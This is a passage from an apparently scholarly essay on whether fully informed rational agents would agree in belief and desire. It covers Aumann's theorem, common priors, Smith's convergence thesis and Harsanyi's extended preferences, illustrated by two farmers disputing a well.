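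This argument seems to apply easily to moral priors. Suppose Ann grew up among naturalists and gives a probability of 0.8 that the wetland matters more than a larger crop, while Ben grew up among farmers and gives it 0.2. Both accept that they would hold each other's opinions if they had been swapped as babies, but neither thinks the swap would have changed how much the wetland matters. By Hanson's argument, they cannot both reasonably keep their probabilities. Bosworth and Taylor draw the same conclusion, and suggest giving more weight to moral views that arose where people could deliberate freely than to views that resemble a captive's sympathy for a captor.

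But Ann can say that growing up among naturalists teaches people to notice a kind of value that farmers miss, and Ben can say the same of growing up among people who depend on the harvest. This is an origin dispute, which Hanson's argument allows. The astronomers could try to settle theirs by checking which kind of training produces better predictions. A moral upbringing is much harder to check without using moral assumptions that the other side rejects. Bosworth and Taylor mention Nietzsche, who traced egalitarian morality to the resentment of slaves and valued aristocratic virtue more highly as a result. An egalitarian could accept the same history and conclude that slaves were better placed than their masters to see what was wrong with slavery.

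Pre-rationality also doesn't determine which prior Ann and Ben should adopt. They would satisfy the demand for a common prior if they both adopted 0.8, both adopted 0.5 or both adopted 0.2. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's paper, recommends the pre-rationality condition for careful consideration but does not find it clearly right.

### Sharing a prior without knowing which

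Even a common prior may not guarantee agreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof also assumes that various things are common knowledge, including what the shared prior is. Without that common knowledge, rational people who share a prior can openly disagree.

In one of his examples, two people called Evens and Odds consider whether the true state, numbered from 1 to 6, is even. Evens can narrow it down to a pair (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6), and Odds to a half (1–3 or 4–6). Evens always starts by thinking the six states equally likely. Odds does too if the true state is 1, 2 or 3, but if it is 4, 5 or 6, he starts with a prior that makes 5 four times as likely as each of the other states.

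Evens always assigns probability 1/2 to "even", and Odds always assigns it 1/3. In the lower half, only one of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 is even, and in the upper half, the extra weight on 5 lowers Odds's probability from 2/3 to 1/3. Both probabilities are therefore common knowledge. If the true state is 1, the two have the same prior and have both updated correctly, yet they disagree. Their shared prior is not common knowledge, because Odds cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens could not rule out state 4, where their priors would differ.

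In a second example without that loophole, Leo and Ulrich still disagree. They have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is, and they settle on 2/3 and 1/2. Two people from the same religious tradition could be in this position if each were sure that they began with the same moral outlook but neither could say exactly what it was.

The disagreement in both examples depends on ignorance about priors. If Evens and Odds each learned the other's prior, and this became common knowledge, Aumann's theorem would apply again. Lederman's objection is therefore a strong reason not to expect agreement from people who respect each other and talk things over, but a weaker reason to doubt that agents who knew everything about each other would agree.

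### Whether there is a moral truth to agree about

If Ann's claim that the wetland matters more than the crop only expresses how she feels, Ben's different feeling is no evidence that she is wrong. Bosworth and Taylor reply that people who argue about morality take their claims to be true, even if philosophers tell them otherwise. The theorem is about what people believe, and it does not require the view they come to agree on to be correct.

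This reply explains why people who believe in moral truth should give weight to each other's moral opinions. It gives less support to the idea that knowledge would lead agents to share the same interests. If there is no moral truth, fully informed agents know this and have no reason to treat each other's attitudes as evidence about it.

Cowen and Hanson state the requirement more strictly. Their account covers a moral dispute if both sides believe in objectively correct answers, can imagine consistent worlds in which each side is right, and agree on what would be true in each of those worlds. Ann and Ben can do this for the refill rate, since a world where the well refills at 30 units a week is easy to describe. They may not be able to do it for the wetland. Given a full description of the herons, the soil and the barley, Ann thinks the wetland matters more in any world that fits the description,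 and Ben thinks it matters less. They disagree about how to classify the worlds, and they can't find out by observation which classification is right.

Even if there is a moral truth, we still have to decide how far to trust someone else's view of it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that if you count someone as your equal in judging a question, you should give their conclusion the same weight as your own. In the urn case, two people who drew four balls each are obviously equals. Ann has no comparable way to tell whether Ben is her equal in judging the value of wetlands, and his opinion of wetlands is one thing that might make her doubt it.

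A person's beliefs and wants are also harder to separate than the theorem suggests. Cowen and Hanson note that one can explain the same choices with different priors by adjusting the utilities to match. Suppose Ben can dig a ditch that saves 4 sacks in a wet year or build a dam that saves 8 sacks in a dry one, and he digs the ditch. He may care equally about every sack and think a wet year has a probability of 3/4, so that the ditch is worth 3 to him and the dam 2. Or he may think wet and dry years equally likely and care three times as much about a sack in a wet year, so that the ditch is worth 6 and the dam 4. The ratio is 3 to 2 either way, so he would make the same choices of this type. If that is right, an observer could describe any two people as having a common prior by treating the difference between them as a difference in what they want.

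### Goods that depend on who is speaking

Bosworth and Taylor themselves allow for lasting disagreement by treating basic claims about the good as indexical. If Ben says "I live on the north bank", Ann learns where Ben lives, but she would be wrong to conclude that *she* lives there, however honest and rational she thinks he is. They argue that "pain is bad" works in the same way. It is true or false, but its truth depends partly on the speaker, so someone else's belief in it is not a reason to adopt it.

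They support this by asking what happens when someone keeps demanding reasons. Recessions are bad because they cause unemployment, and unemployment is bad because it leaves people dissatisfied with their lives. If the person keeps asking why, at some point the only honest answer is that something just is bad. They find that reasons run out in the same way for self-knowledge. The philosopher John Perry described a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, and finally realises that he is that person. He could have known many facts about the bag's owner without knowing that *he* was the owner, and if someone asked how he knew that he was himself, he could only say that he just knew.

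The comparison is suggestive, but many kinds of justification eventually reach a point where no further reason can be given. Someone who keeps asking why a number is equal to itself will also get "it just is", and nobody concludes that arithmetic depends on the speaker. Bosworth and Taylor also admit that few people think of their own values as depending on the speaker. A Christian normally thinks a Muslim is mistaken about God, not that the Muslim's belief is true from the Muslim's point of view.

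Under Bosworth and Taylor's proposal, rational people should still agree on a good deal. They may disagree about whether pain is bad, but they should agree about whether unemployment causes pain, and that if pain is bad, unemployment is bad too. A believer and an atheist should reach the same probability that God exists. The believer may then revise her basic values and hold that faith is good in itself. Bosworth and Taylor allow this, but concede that it may look arbitrary.

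If they are right, Ann and Ben could both know everything, give different answers about what is good, and both be correct, just as they can both be correct when they give different answers about where they live. The advice to the two egoists with one seat had the same structure.

### Agreeing on every proposition and wanting different things

Suppose that all five conditions hold in version (c) of the quarrel over the well. Ann and Ben now assign the same probability to every proposition. Both are certain that getting the ten units would be good for Ann and just as good for Ben, and that an even split would produce the most barley. Each still wants the water on their own field. Aumann's theorem equalises their probabilities, but their choices also depend on what they want, which the theorem does not constrain.

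Treating another person's judgement as evidence does remove one class of conflicts. Aaronson describes a related result, that rational people with a common prior would not speculate against each other in shares. If I offer to sell you a share for $50 because I think it is worth less, my offer gives you a reason to think so too, and you decline. Such bets depend on each side thinking the other is wrong, whereas the quarrel over the ten units continues even when neither thinks so.

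Cowen and Hanson's objection to self-favouring beliefs has the same limit. Their rule, indexical independence, is different from Bosworth and Taylor's condition. It says that John should not think he reasons better than Mary merely because he is the one judging. Ann can obey this rule perfectly. She doesn't think that her field is more fertile or that her need is greater, but she still wants the water because the field is hers.

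Shared beliefs imply a shared interest only with two more premises. The first is that some outcome is best from an impartial point of view, and the second is that a rational agent who believes this will want that outcome most. An egoist can accept that a neutral observer would choose the even split and still reject the second premise. Agents might also bargain until they act as if they had one prior and one utility function, but such a bargain presupposes that they want different things.

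### Agents who want the same thing and fight about how to get it

Agents with identical goals can also disagree about how to achieve them. An online question, *Do agents with (mutually known) identical utility functions but irreconcilable knowledge sometimes fight?*, describes a community that has merged all its members' values into one. Its members specialise until they can no longer follow each other's reasoning, and they disagree about where one specialism ends and another begins. For example, a decision theorist may claim to know things about the future of AI that machine learning researchers don't, and the researchers may not believe it. Each side might then be tempted to impose its own way in the disputed area for the sake of the goal they share.

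Expertise that people cannot explain is not enough to cause this disagreement. The urn-drawers never showed each other a ball, and experts could likewise exchange verdicts without giving reasons. But they also need some common view of how much each verdict is worth, which the specialists lack. The specialists are like Aumann's coin-tossers who don't know how many tosses the other has made, except that they may also have different priors about whose tosses count. If they do, no amount of further talk is guaranteed to make them agree.

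Van den Steen (2008), in *Authority versus Persuasion*, models such a struggle inside a firm. A manager and an employee both gain if a project succeeds. Neither has private information, but they have different priors, so the manager is confident that option X will work and the employee that option Y will. Their interests are not identical, because only the employee bears the cost of effort, but both want to choose whichever option is correct. The manager can try to persuade the employee by paying for new public evidence, or can use authority by making disobedience costly.

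The employee obeys only if the penalty for disobeying is at least αγ(2ν − 1), where γ is what success is worth to him, α is how much the decision adds to the chance of success, and ν is his confidence in Y. If αγ is worth 10 sacks of barley and he is 80 percent sure, the penalty has to be at least 6 sacks. Oddly for anyone who hopes that shared goals will bring peace, the more the employee cares about the project succeeding, the heavier the penalty must be to make him go along with what he sees as a mistake.

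Persuasion also carries a risk, because the new evidence that the manager expects to favour X may favour Y instead, and an employee who would have obeyed before may then refuse. The manager still has a reason to try persuasion when the project depends on the employee's effort, because people work harder on plans they believe in.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that better communication will help AI systems that share a goal. It would not help Van den Steen's pair, who have nothing left to tell each other. Their dispute ends when the project's outcome shows both of them which option was right. But the harvest would not settle Ann and Ben's dispute over who should have had the water.

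## Whether fully informed desires would converge

Ann and Ben can agree about every fact and still both want the last ten units of water. But information might also change what they want. People often lose interest in something once they find out what it is like. Some philosophers think that complete information and perfect reasoning would make everyone's desires match. This is called the convergence thesis, and its best-known defence is Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994).

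### How Smith argued for convergence

Smith wanted to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict. Moral judgements seem to concern objective matters, people who judge an act to be right seem to have some motive to do it, and, according to Hume, beliefs move people only in combination with desires. Smith therefore treated a judgement about what you have reason to do as a belief about what a fully rational version of you would want you to do. For example, Ann has a reason to share the water if a fully rational Ann, considering the actual Ann's situation, would want her to share it.

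Smith took the requirements of correct beliefs and correct deliberation from Bernard Williams, but thought Williams had neglected the most important part of deliberation, the search for a set of desires that one can justify as a whole. A person compares her desires, looks for more general desires that would unify them, and gives up those that don't fit. This resembles what John Rawls called "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts her moral judgements and principles to each other.

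*Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) gives an example of how people could come to share the same desires. Two people each want their own friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that would justify this, find none they are willing to call relevant, and end up wanting everyone to flourish.

Smith's argument for the convergence thesis has five steps:

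1. What a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational.
2. When people argue about whether there is a reason to do something, they are talking about the same thing and can contradict each other.
3. If fully rational people could want different things, there would only be reasons-for-Ann and reasons-for-Ben. Each person's reasons would also depend on the desires she happened to start with, which is arbitrary.
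4. So if anyone has reasons at all, all fully rational agents would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.
5. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious.

The first four steps do not show that anyone's desires would converge. Someone who accepted them but rejected the fifth could conclude that nobody has a reason to do anything, which Hubin considers a serious drawback.

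Sobel rejects the second and third steps as arguments for convergence. Ann and Ben can have a real disagreement about whether *Ann* has a reason to drain the wetland, even if her reasons depend on her own desires, just as they can disagree about what red wine does to the body. A desire can also provide a reason without being rationally required. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate, even though a fully rational person could have preferred vanilla. Sobel adds that if Smith were right, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain unless all rational agents converged.

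### Matching desires and opposed interests

Even if the convergence thesis were true, it might not bring harmony. Smith's rational agents need to share desires only in the first-person sense, as Ann and Ben do when each wants the larger slice of cake for themselves. The two egoists with one seat could agree about what each has reason to do. Sharing first-person desires goes further than that agreement, but it leaves room for the same rivalry.

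Sobel's simplest example is a world where every fully rational agent desires only their own pleasure. Their desires match perfectly, so the thesis is true there. But suppose Ann and Ben live in that world and get all their pleasure from their own barley:

| Preference | In the first person, for both farmers | Ann's ranking, with names | Ben's ranking, with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | I take all the water | Ann takes all | Ben takes all |
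| **Second** | We split it | They split it | They split it |
| **Third** | We foul the well | They foul the well | They foul the well |
| **Last** | The other takes all | Ben takes all | Ann takes all |

The two farmers would state their desires in the same first-person words, but each most wants the outcome that the other least wants. They would share an interest only if they converged on agent-neutral aims, which are aims that don't refer to the person who holds them.

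Smith thought that some reasons are agent-relative. In one of his examples, you are standing on a beach while your child drowns to your right and two strangers drown to your left. You can't reach both sides, and you swim right because your child is there. Smith thought you had a reason to save people in general and a separate reason to save your own child. Howard (2024) argues in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View* that this second kind of reason is hard to combine with convergence.

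Suppose your child and a stranger's child are drowning, the stranger is there too, and there is only one life-preserver. Smith held that what people have reason to do is what it is desirable for them to do, and that what is desirable does not vary from person to person. It would then be desirable that your child survive rather than the stranger's, and also that the stranger's child survive rather than yours. According to Howard, both can be true only if the two outcomes are equally desirable. A bystander might think they are, but neither parent does. Smith could say that full rationality would remove the parents' bias, but then he would lose each parent's special reason to save their own child, which he wanted to keep.

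Howard's solution depends on a difference between events and aims. Suppose a trick of the light makes one drowning child look like two, and you take one to be your own and the other to be a stranger's. Saving "my child" and saving "the stranger's child" would be the same event, but Howard thinks the first aim is more worthy of your desire. He thinks it is good without qualification, not merely from your point of view. But only you can adopt it, because only you can think of the child as *mine* in the way that you do. So all rational agents could agree that each parent's aim is good, although each parent can adopt only their own.

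This may make Smith's theory consistent, but it does not end the conflict. On Howard's account, each parent still has a reason to grab the life-preserver. The parents could be fully informed and fully rational, agree completely about the value of each other's aims, and still fight over it. They need not be selfish either, since each is trying to save someone else.

### Tastes and ideals

Whether desires converge depends on how closely they have to match. Two people might both want to play the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or both want to listen to music. Sobel calls the first match thicker, because it specifies more about what they want. We can probably always find a thin match, since perhaps all rational agents want to avoid mistakes. But it doesn't help Ann and Ben that both want "a good use of the water" if she wants it for herons and he wants it for barley. Sobel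 worries that unless Smith says how thick the match has to be, Smith could answer every apparent disagreement by describing the desires more vaguely.

Tastes are an obvious obstacle to a thick match, because nobody expects full information to make everyone prefer chocolate to vanilla. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. He preferred beer to wine, but could agree that if he had preferred wine, he would have had a reason to go to a bar with good wine. People with different tastes can therefore agree about what to do in each other's circumstances.

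This reply does not work for every preference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach, but this is a taste, since he is willing to eat spinach if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, which is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be.

Sobel sees two ways in which rational agents might still converge. One is that they might treat all their preferences as tastes and want only to satisfy whatever preferences they happen to have. But then they would have no ideals, and Smith's theory would not be distinctive, because a follower of Hume could accept this kind of convergence. The agents could also still be rivals, since wanting to satisfy one's own preferences can lead to as much conflict as wanting one's own pleasure.

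The other way for fully informed desires to converge is for all rational agents to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and to hold the same ideals. In version (b) of the quarrel over the well, Ann may want the wetland to survive even if she stops caring about herons, while Ben regards caring about herons as a hobby. They could know everything about the wetland and still disagree about whether concern for it is a taste or an ideal.

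People also have ideals that they do not think reason requires. Gibbard calls these existential ideals, because they are choices about what kind of person to be. For example, someone might want to go on dressing fashionably even if she stopped caring how she looked, without thinking it irrational for other people to dress badly. If becoming fully rational led everyone to her ideal, she would be wrong to think that reason does not require it. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, so Sobel concludes that Smith must expect existential ideals to disappear.

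### What past agreement shows

Smith drew his evidence for convergence from the history of moral argument. He thought that people overlook how much they already agree, and that arguments had helped to end disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. People in one community also share words such as "cruel" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate. He attributed some of the remaining disputes to poor reasoning.

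Sobel replies that people have often come to agree for other reasons. Many of the arguments that produced moral consensus contained factual or logical mistakes. Often the audience was in a poor position to object, or already shared a moral vocabulary, an education and a culture with the speaker. Some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their case. Agreement reached in these ways is not evidence about what happens when fully informed people reason well.

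A shared vocabulary can make reasoning seem to produce more agreement than it does. If two people already use "cruel" in the same way, an argument that some practice is cruel may only show them that they already agree. Smith accepted Derek Parfit's suggestion that belief in God had held back moral reasoning, so that non-religious ethics is still young. Sobel points out that this weakens Smith's evidence, because much of the past agreement depended on religious authority.

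Sobel thinks that to support the thesis, Smith needs a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even those cases would involve only human beings, while the thesis concerns every possible rational agent. Sobel remarks that if agreement among all actual people were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters. We can use evidence about whether real people's values converge with reflection to judge whether human conflicts are likely to fade, but not to establish the thesis.

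### Reasoning that drives people apart

Hubin grants Smith that learning facts can change even basic desires. A man who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may discover how much they frighten his family, and try to lose his enthusiasm. But he tries because he already wants not to frighten them. Someone without that desire could learn the same fact and feel no pressure to change.

Making desires more coherent may not make them converge either. Suppose one person wants other people to flourish for its own sake, and another wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. Hubin sees no reason to think that making their desires more systematic would bring the two closer together. Humans may all have some gentler desires that reasoning can build on, and may also be inclined to seek consensus. If so, their desires would converge because they are human, and the desires of other kinds of rational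 agents might not.

Reflection can also make a small disagreement larger. In another of Hubin's examples, you and I begin with slightly different views about how steeply income tax should rise with income. As we learn more and look for principles behind our views, I come to want a radically equal society and you come to want one where people keep what they earn.

Hubin's third doubt applies even to two people who start with the same desires. He calls a new set of desires an *admissible successor* of an old one if a person could move from the old set to the new one by correcting her beliefs and deliberating well, without making a rational error. He thinks it almost certain that some sets of desires have more than one admissible successor, because people can systematise the same desires in different ways.

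Suppose Ann wants to keep the wetland wet, protect the barn owls and leave the lane unlit. She could unify these desires by wanting wild things to thrive, or by wanting the valley to stay as it was in her childhood. If beavers arrived, the first desire would give her a reason to welcome them and the second a reason to keep them out. Two perfect copies of Ann, with the same information and no mistakes in their reasoning, could therefore end up with opposing desires about the beavers. If Hubin is right, there may be no fact about what a fully rational Ann would want that is independent of the path her reasoning happens to take.

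Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers what to do if moral facts depend on the preferences of idealised advisers and the advisers still disagree. Such a theory needs a way to combine their rankings, much as an election combines votes.

### The successful criminal and the coherent Caligula

Because Smith requires every fully rational agent to converge, a single exception would refute his view. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his own organisation. As *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* explains the case, the criminal understands what he is doing to his victims and does not care. He has not overlooked any evidence or argument, made an error in reasoning or given in to weakness of will.

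Smith answered Harman that such a man is intellectually arrogant, because he sticks to his own view when so many people reject it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this answer is inadequate, since a more modest criminal could listen carefully to everyone who disagrees, accept every fact they mention, and still not want to stop.

Gibbard gives a more extreme example, an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people and whose other desires all fit with this one. More information about pain would not change his mind, since he wants his victims to feel pain. Sharon Street, who thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the agent's own values, accepts that such a character is possible and that he would have reason to torture people. Many philosophers take this implication as an objection to her view. But one could think that Caligula has every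 reason to stop without thinking that more information would make him want to.

If it is a fact that suffering is bad, a fully informed Caligula would presumably know it. But Hubin notes that Smith cannot include moral facts among those his ideal agents know, because Smith is trying to explain what is valuable by what those agents would want. Someone who thinks that moral facts exist independently of anyone's desires can include them, but then has to show that anyone who believed suffering was bad would want to prevent it. Caligula might believe it and not care, much as the egoist can know which outcome is best overall and still prefer another.

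Caligula is a counterexample to the claim that all possible agents would converge, but he shows little about how common agents like him are. Most people who hurt others also want things that cruelty puts at risk, such as affection or trust, so learning more about the effects of cruelty may give them a reason to change.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Some philosophers doubt that a fully informed agent could exist. They first raised this criticism against a related theory, on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she had full information. Critics of this theory include Velleman (1988, *Brandt's Definition of Good*), Sobel (1994), Connie Rosati (1995) and Don Loeb (1995). Sobel observes that Smith's theory of reasons uses much the same idea.

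In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Sobel thinks we should consult her informed desires because they respond to what the marriage would really be like. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, where people cleanse their palates so that each flavour tastes as it should. The comparison explains why information improves a person's choice, but gives no reason to expect different tasters to choose the same flavour.

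Full information is harder to get when the options are whole lives. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares this with choosing between two films. To know which you would rather see, you need to know how each would affect you, and only someone who has seen both can know that. An adviser comparing lives would similarly have to experience every life open to you, but seeing things from one point of view can prevent a person from seeing them from another.

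Rosati's example, as Norlin reports it, is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between these lives also means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream does not change your tastes. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would need a character so changeable that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer one of them. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown how puzzling such an adviser would be, but not that she is impossible.

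The adviser might live the lives one after another. If she remembers the earlier ones, she can't know what it is like to come to a later one fresh. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, mentions surprise and novelty as experiences that a fully informed agent could not have. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she may remember judging the lives differently from within each one. She would then need a further standard to decide which judgement to trust.

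Baker's own objection is that no agent could be both omniscient and perfectly rational. He argues that a rational agent must be able to deliberate about something, but you cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do something if you are already certain, on grounds other than your own deliberation, that you will do it. An omniscient agent would have this certainty about all her actions, so she could never deliberate. Baker adds that Smith can't avoid the problem by giving the agent only the relevant facts. To say which facts are relevant, Smith would need to know what there is reason to do, which is what he is using the agent to explain.

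Norlin suggests that a defender of full information could require the adviser to know only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. This may be enough for a theory of one person's good, but it makes convergence harder to defend. If Ann and Ben can grasp different things, their advisers will have different information, and there is less reason to expect the advisers to want the same things.

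Shemmer also points out that information does not guarantee goodwill. An adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for his less informed self, just as John might want his neighbour to clean their shared path for John's own benefit. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the adviser's desires were supposed to explain what that is. If knowledge alone would not make the adviser benevolent towards his less informed self, it is unlikely to make him benevolent towards everyone else.

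### Smith's second attempt

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concluded that his book of thirty years earlier had failed to show that ideal reasoners would converge. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises and works towards a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could not reasonably reject.

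To decide whether either of them is an ideal reasoner, we would need to know whose premises were credible. We cannot judge credibility by who has discovered what is desirable, because Smith was using ideal reasoners to establish what is desirable. In 1994 he blamed disagreement on arrogance and group-think. He now admits he could not define these faults without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would reach.

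Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A parasite lives off a host, for example, so a good parasite does this well. An agent finds out about the world and acts to satisfy its desires. Smith concludes that an ideal agent would very reliably do what it has most reason to do, in every situation it might face.

An agent's own later desires could get in its way, and so could interference by other agents. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's readings of the case, on which the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier self schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday, and his Tuesday self regrets it, so the two are in effect in conflict.

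Suppose an agent's reasons depend only on whatever it happens to want. Then the agent can count on success only if its own later desires happen to fit with its present ones. It also needs other agents to have desires that fit with its own, or to be too weak or too far away to stop it. Smith thinks that this makes its success too fragile. It would be more secure if all ideal agents had two further desires:

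- **To help:** that everyone have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires.
- **Not to interfere:** that they themselves not obstruct anyone's use of those capacities, unless that use would itself interfere with others.

Smith therefore makes these desires part of what it is to be an ideal agent. All possible ideal agents share them but may differ in all their other desires, so the convergence he recovers is much more limited than the one he claimed in 1994. He now says he was wrong to require non-moral reasons to be the same for everyone, because people should be free to decide how they want to live.

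By this standard the coherent Caligula is a defective agent, since he has neither desire. But it is not clear why the standard should include these desires. Ann's desire not to interfere makes Ben's plans more secure, while her own plans depend on *Ben's* having that desire. Smith connects the two by supposing that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. The comparison with parasites does not support this, because a tapeworm can be a very successful parasite without sparing other tapeworms. Smith defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

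Even if Smith is right, an ideal Ann and an ideal Ben could still compete for the last ten units of water. Neither would want to wreck the other's pump, and each would want the other to be able to farm. But each could also want a larger harvest of their own, and the two shared desires don't settle whether taking seven units counts as interfering. Smith accepts that these desires are vague in content and weight, and expects people to need social rules to make them precise, so Ann and Ben would have to agree on a rule for dividing the water.

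## Whether imagining oneself in another's place yields common preferences

To look for such a rule, Ann and Ben could each imagine being the other. If each imagined having the other's tastes, memories and debts as well as the other's field, they might come to judge both lives the same way. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would have to. He also thought that a fair-minded person would rank outcomes as if they had an equal chance of being either farmer.

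### Preferring to be someone else

An ordinary preference compares situations, such as Ann having the water and Ben having it. An *extended preference* compares pairs (x, i), where (x, i) means being person i in situation x. For instance, Ann might rather be herself with half the water than be Ben with all of it. Economists took an interest in extended preferences because they wanted to compare how well off different people are. Each person's ordinary preferences show what is better for that person, but not whether Ann with half the water is better off than Ben with none.

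Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that extended preferences are perfectly intelligible, against the objection that no one can have them because Ann could not possibly have been Ben. A deluded man called Heimson can believe that he himself is David Hume while knowing that Heimson is not Hume, and a preference can have this kind of first-person content too. Ann can have such a preference without forgetting who she is, because people often prefer what they know to be false, as when someone who is ill would prefer to be well.

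On this account, Ann's ordinary preferences are the extended preferences she has between being Ann in one situation and being Ann in another. So two people could have identical extended preferences and still have a conflict of interest. Ann and Ben might both most like to be whichever farmer has all the water, in which case each would want the water for themselves. Even if Harsanyi was right that everyone has the same extended preferences, this would not give Ann and Ben a common aim, though it would give them a common scale for measuring what each stands to gain.

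### Harsanyi's argument from causes

Harsanyi's argument, as Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs it, has four steps:

1. Everyone's preferences have causes, such as genes, upbringing and experience.
2. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences, so a single psychological formula covers everybody.
3. We can add these causes to the description of what people are ranking. Instead of comparing farming with fishing, people would compare farming after an upbringing that makes one love farming with fishing after an upbringing that makes one love fishing.
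4. Once the descriptions include everything that could make two people differ, nothing is left to make them rank the descriptions differently.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm also concluded that preferences defined in this way are "necessarily identical". Kenneth Arrow similarly proposed counting the ability to appreciate wine as one of the goods a person receives, along with the wine.

Broome offers his own preference as a counterexample. He would rather live as an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than as a financial adviser, with a financial adviser's characteristics, because an academic has a slight chance of making a worthwhile contribution to knowledge. He realises that he would value knowledge less if he were a financial adviser, but he compares the two lives using the values he has now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Adding the causes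 of each person's values to the descriptions of the two lives doesn't remove this disagreement.

The argument fails at the fourth step. The causes of preference are features of the lives that someone compares, and they also influence the person making the comparison. Including these causes in the descriptions of the lives does not stop them from influencing that person. Broome writes the formula as U(x, χ; φ), where x is a situation, χ is a set of personal characteristics and φ stands for the causes that have acted on the person doing the ranking. The formula is the same for everyone, but it produces a different ranking for each value of φ.

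He illustrates this with a simpler formula for a person's preferences between comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, which depend on the person's age, *t*:

U(*c*, *e*; *t*) = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

Suppose everybody comes to value comfort more and excitement less as they age. Given a choice between a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement and one with 40 units of comfort and 60 of excitement, an 80-year-old will choose the more comfortable life and a 20-year-old the more exciting one. Their preferences differ even though the same law of psychology applies to both.

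We can't get a single ranking by giving each life the score that the person living it would give it, because the formula shows only how each person ranks the options, and its scores can't be compared between people of different ages. Using natural logarithms, the comfortable 80-year-old and the excited 20-year-old both score about 4.0, so their lives seem equally good. If we multiply the formula by 100/*t*, it describes the same preferences at every age, but the scores become 5.0 for the 80-year-old and 20.1 for the 20-year-old.

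Broome accepts that something can be both a cause and an object of preference. People care about their education, for example, and their education affects what they care about. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, explores how to describe types of people so that a person's type is both a cause and an object of preference. He still finds no proof that everyone would share the same preferences over types. A cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan could each imagine being the other and still disagree about whether it would be worse to be a cricket enthusiast made to watch baseball or a baseball fan made to watch cricket.

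### Whether better information would help

Broome separately discusses another argument in Harsanyi's writings. If Ann had all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left. Living Ben's life would therefore be exactly as good for Ann, or for anyone else, as it is for Ben. If well-informed, rational people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all rank Ann's and Ben's lives the same way.

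Broome accepts the claim about personality but denies that well-informed people would all have the same preference. He values opportunities to add to knowledge and the financial adviser values opulence, and he doubts that either is irrational, ill-informed or even objectively wrong. In his view, life contains several kinds of good, and no objective scale fully ranks amounts of one against amounts of another. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters can reject this, because one life would then contain more happiness than the other. Whether informed extended preferences match therefore depends on whether there is ultimately only one kind of good.

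Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome, and show that differing extended preferences cause trouble for anyone who hopes to base comparisons of well-being on them. Suppose Ann and Ben each want a fair to come to the village. Each also thinks so little of the other's tastes that, if they had to be the other, they would rather the fair stayed away. They might have these rankings:

| Rank | Ann's extended preferences | Ben's extended preferences |
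|---|---|---|
| **1** | Be Ben, without a fair | Be Ann, without a fair |
| **2** | Be Ann, with a fair | Be Ben, with a fair |
| **3** | Be Ann, without a fair | Be Ben, without a fair |
| **4** | Be Ben, with a fair | Be Ann, with a fair |

Ann and Ben would both rather be Ben without a fair than Ann with one, and both would rather be Ann without a fair than Ben with one. If we accept these shared preferences and each person's preference about their own life, the rankings form a cycle. Ann with a fair is better off than Ann without one, who is better off than Ben with one, who is better off than Ben without one, who is better off than Ann with one.

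We could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to rank Ann's possible lives as Ann does, which economists call the *principle of acceptance*. But Greaves and Lederman find no good argument that informed and rational people would all do so. They think that someone who wants to base well-being on extended preferences has three options, all bad:

- **Give up the principle.** The theory then conflicts with what people want for their own lives.
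- **Require informed people to follow the facts about who is better off, but let them differ where there is no such fact.** Any disagreement between informed people then implies that the two lives are incomparable, and in a large population somebody will disagree about almost any pair.
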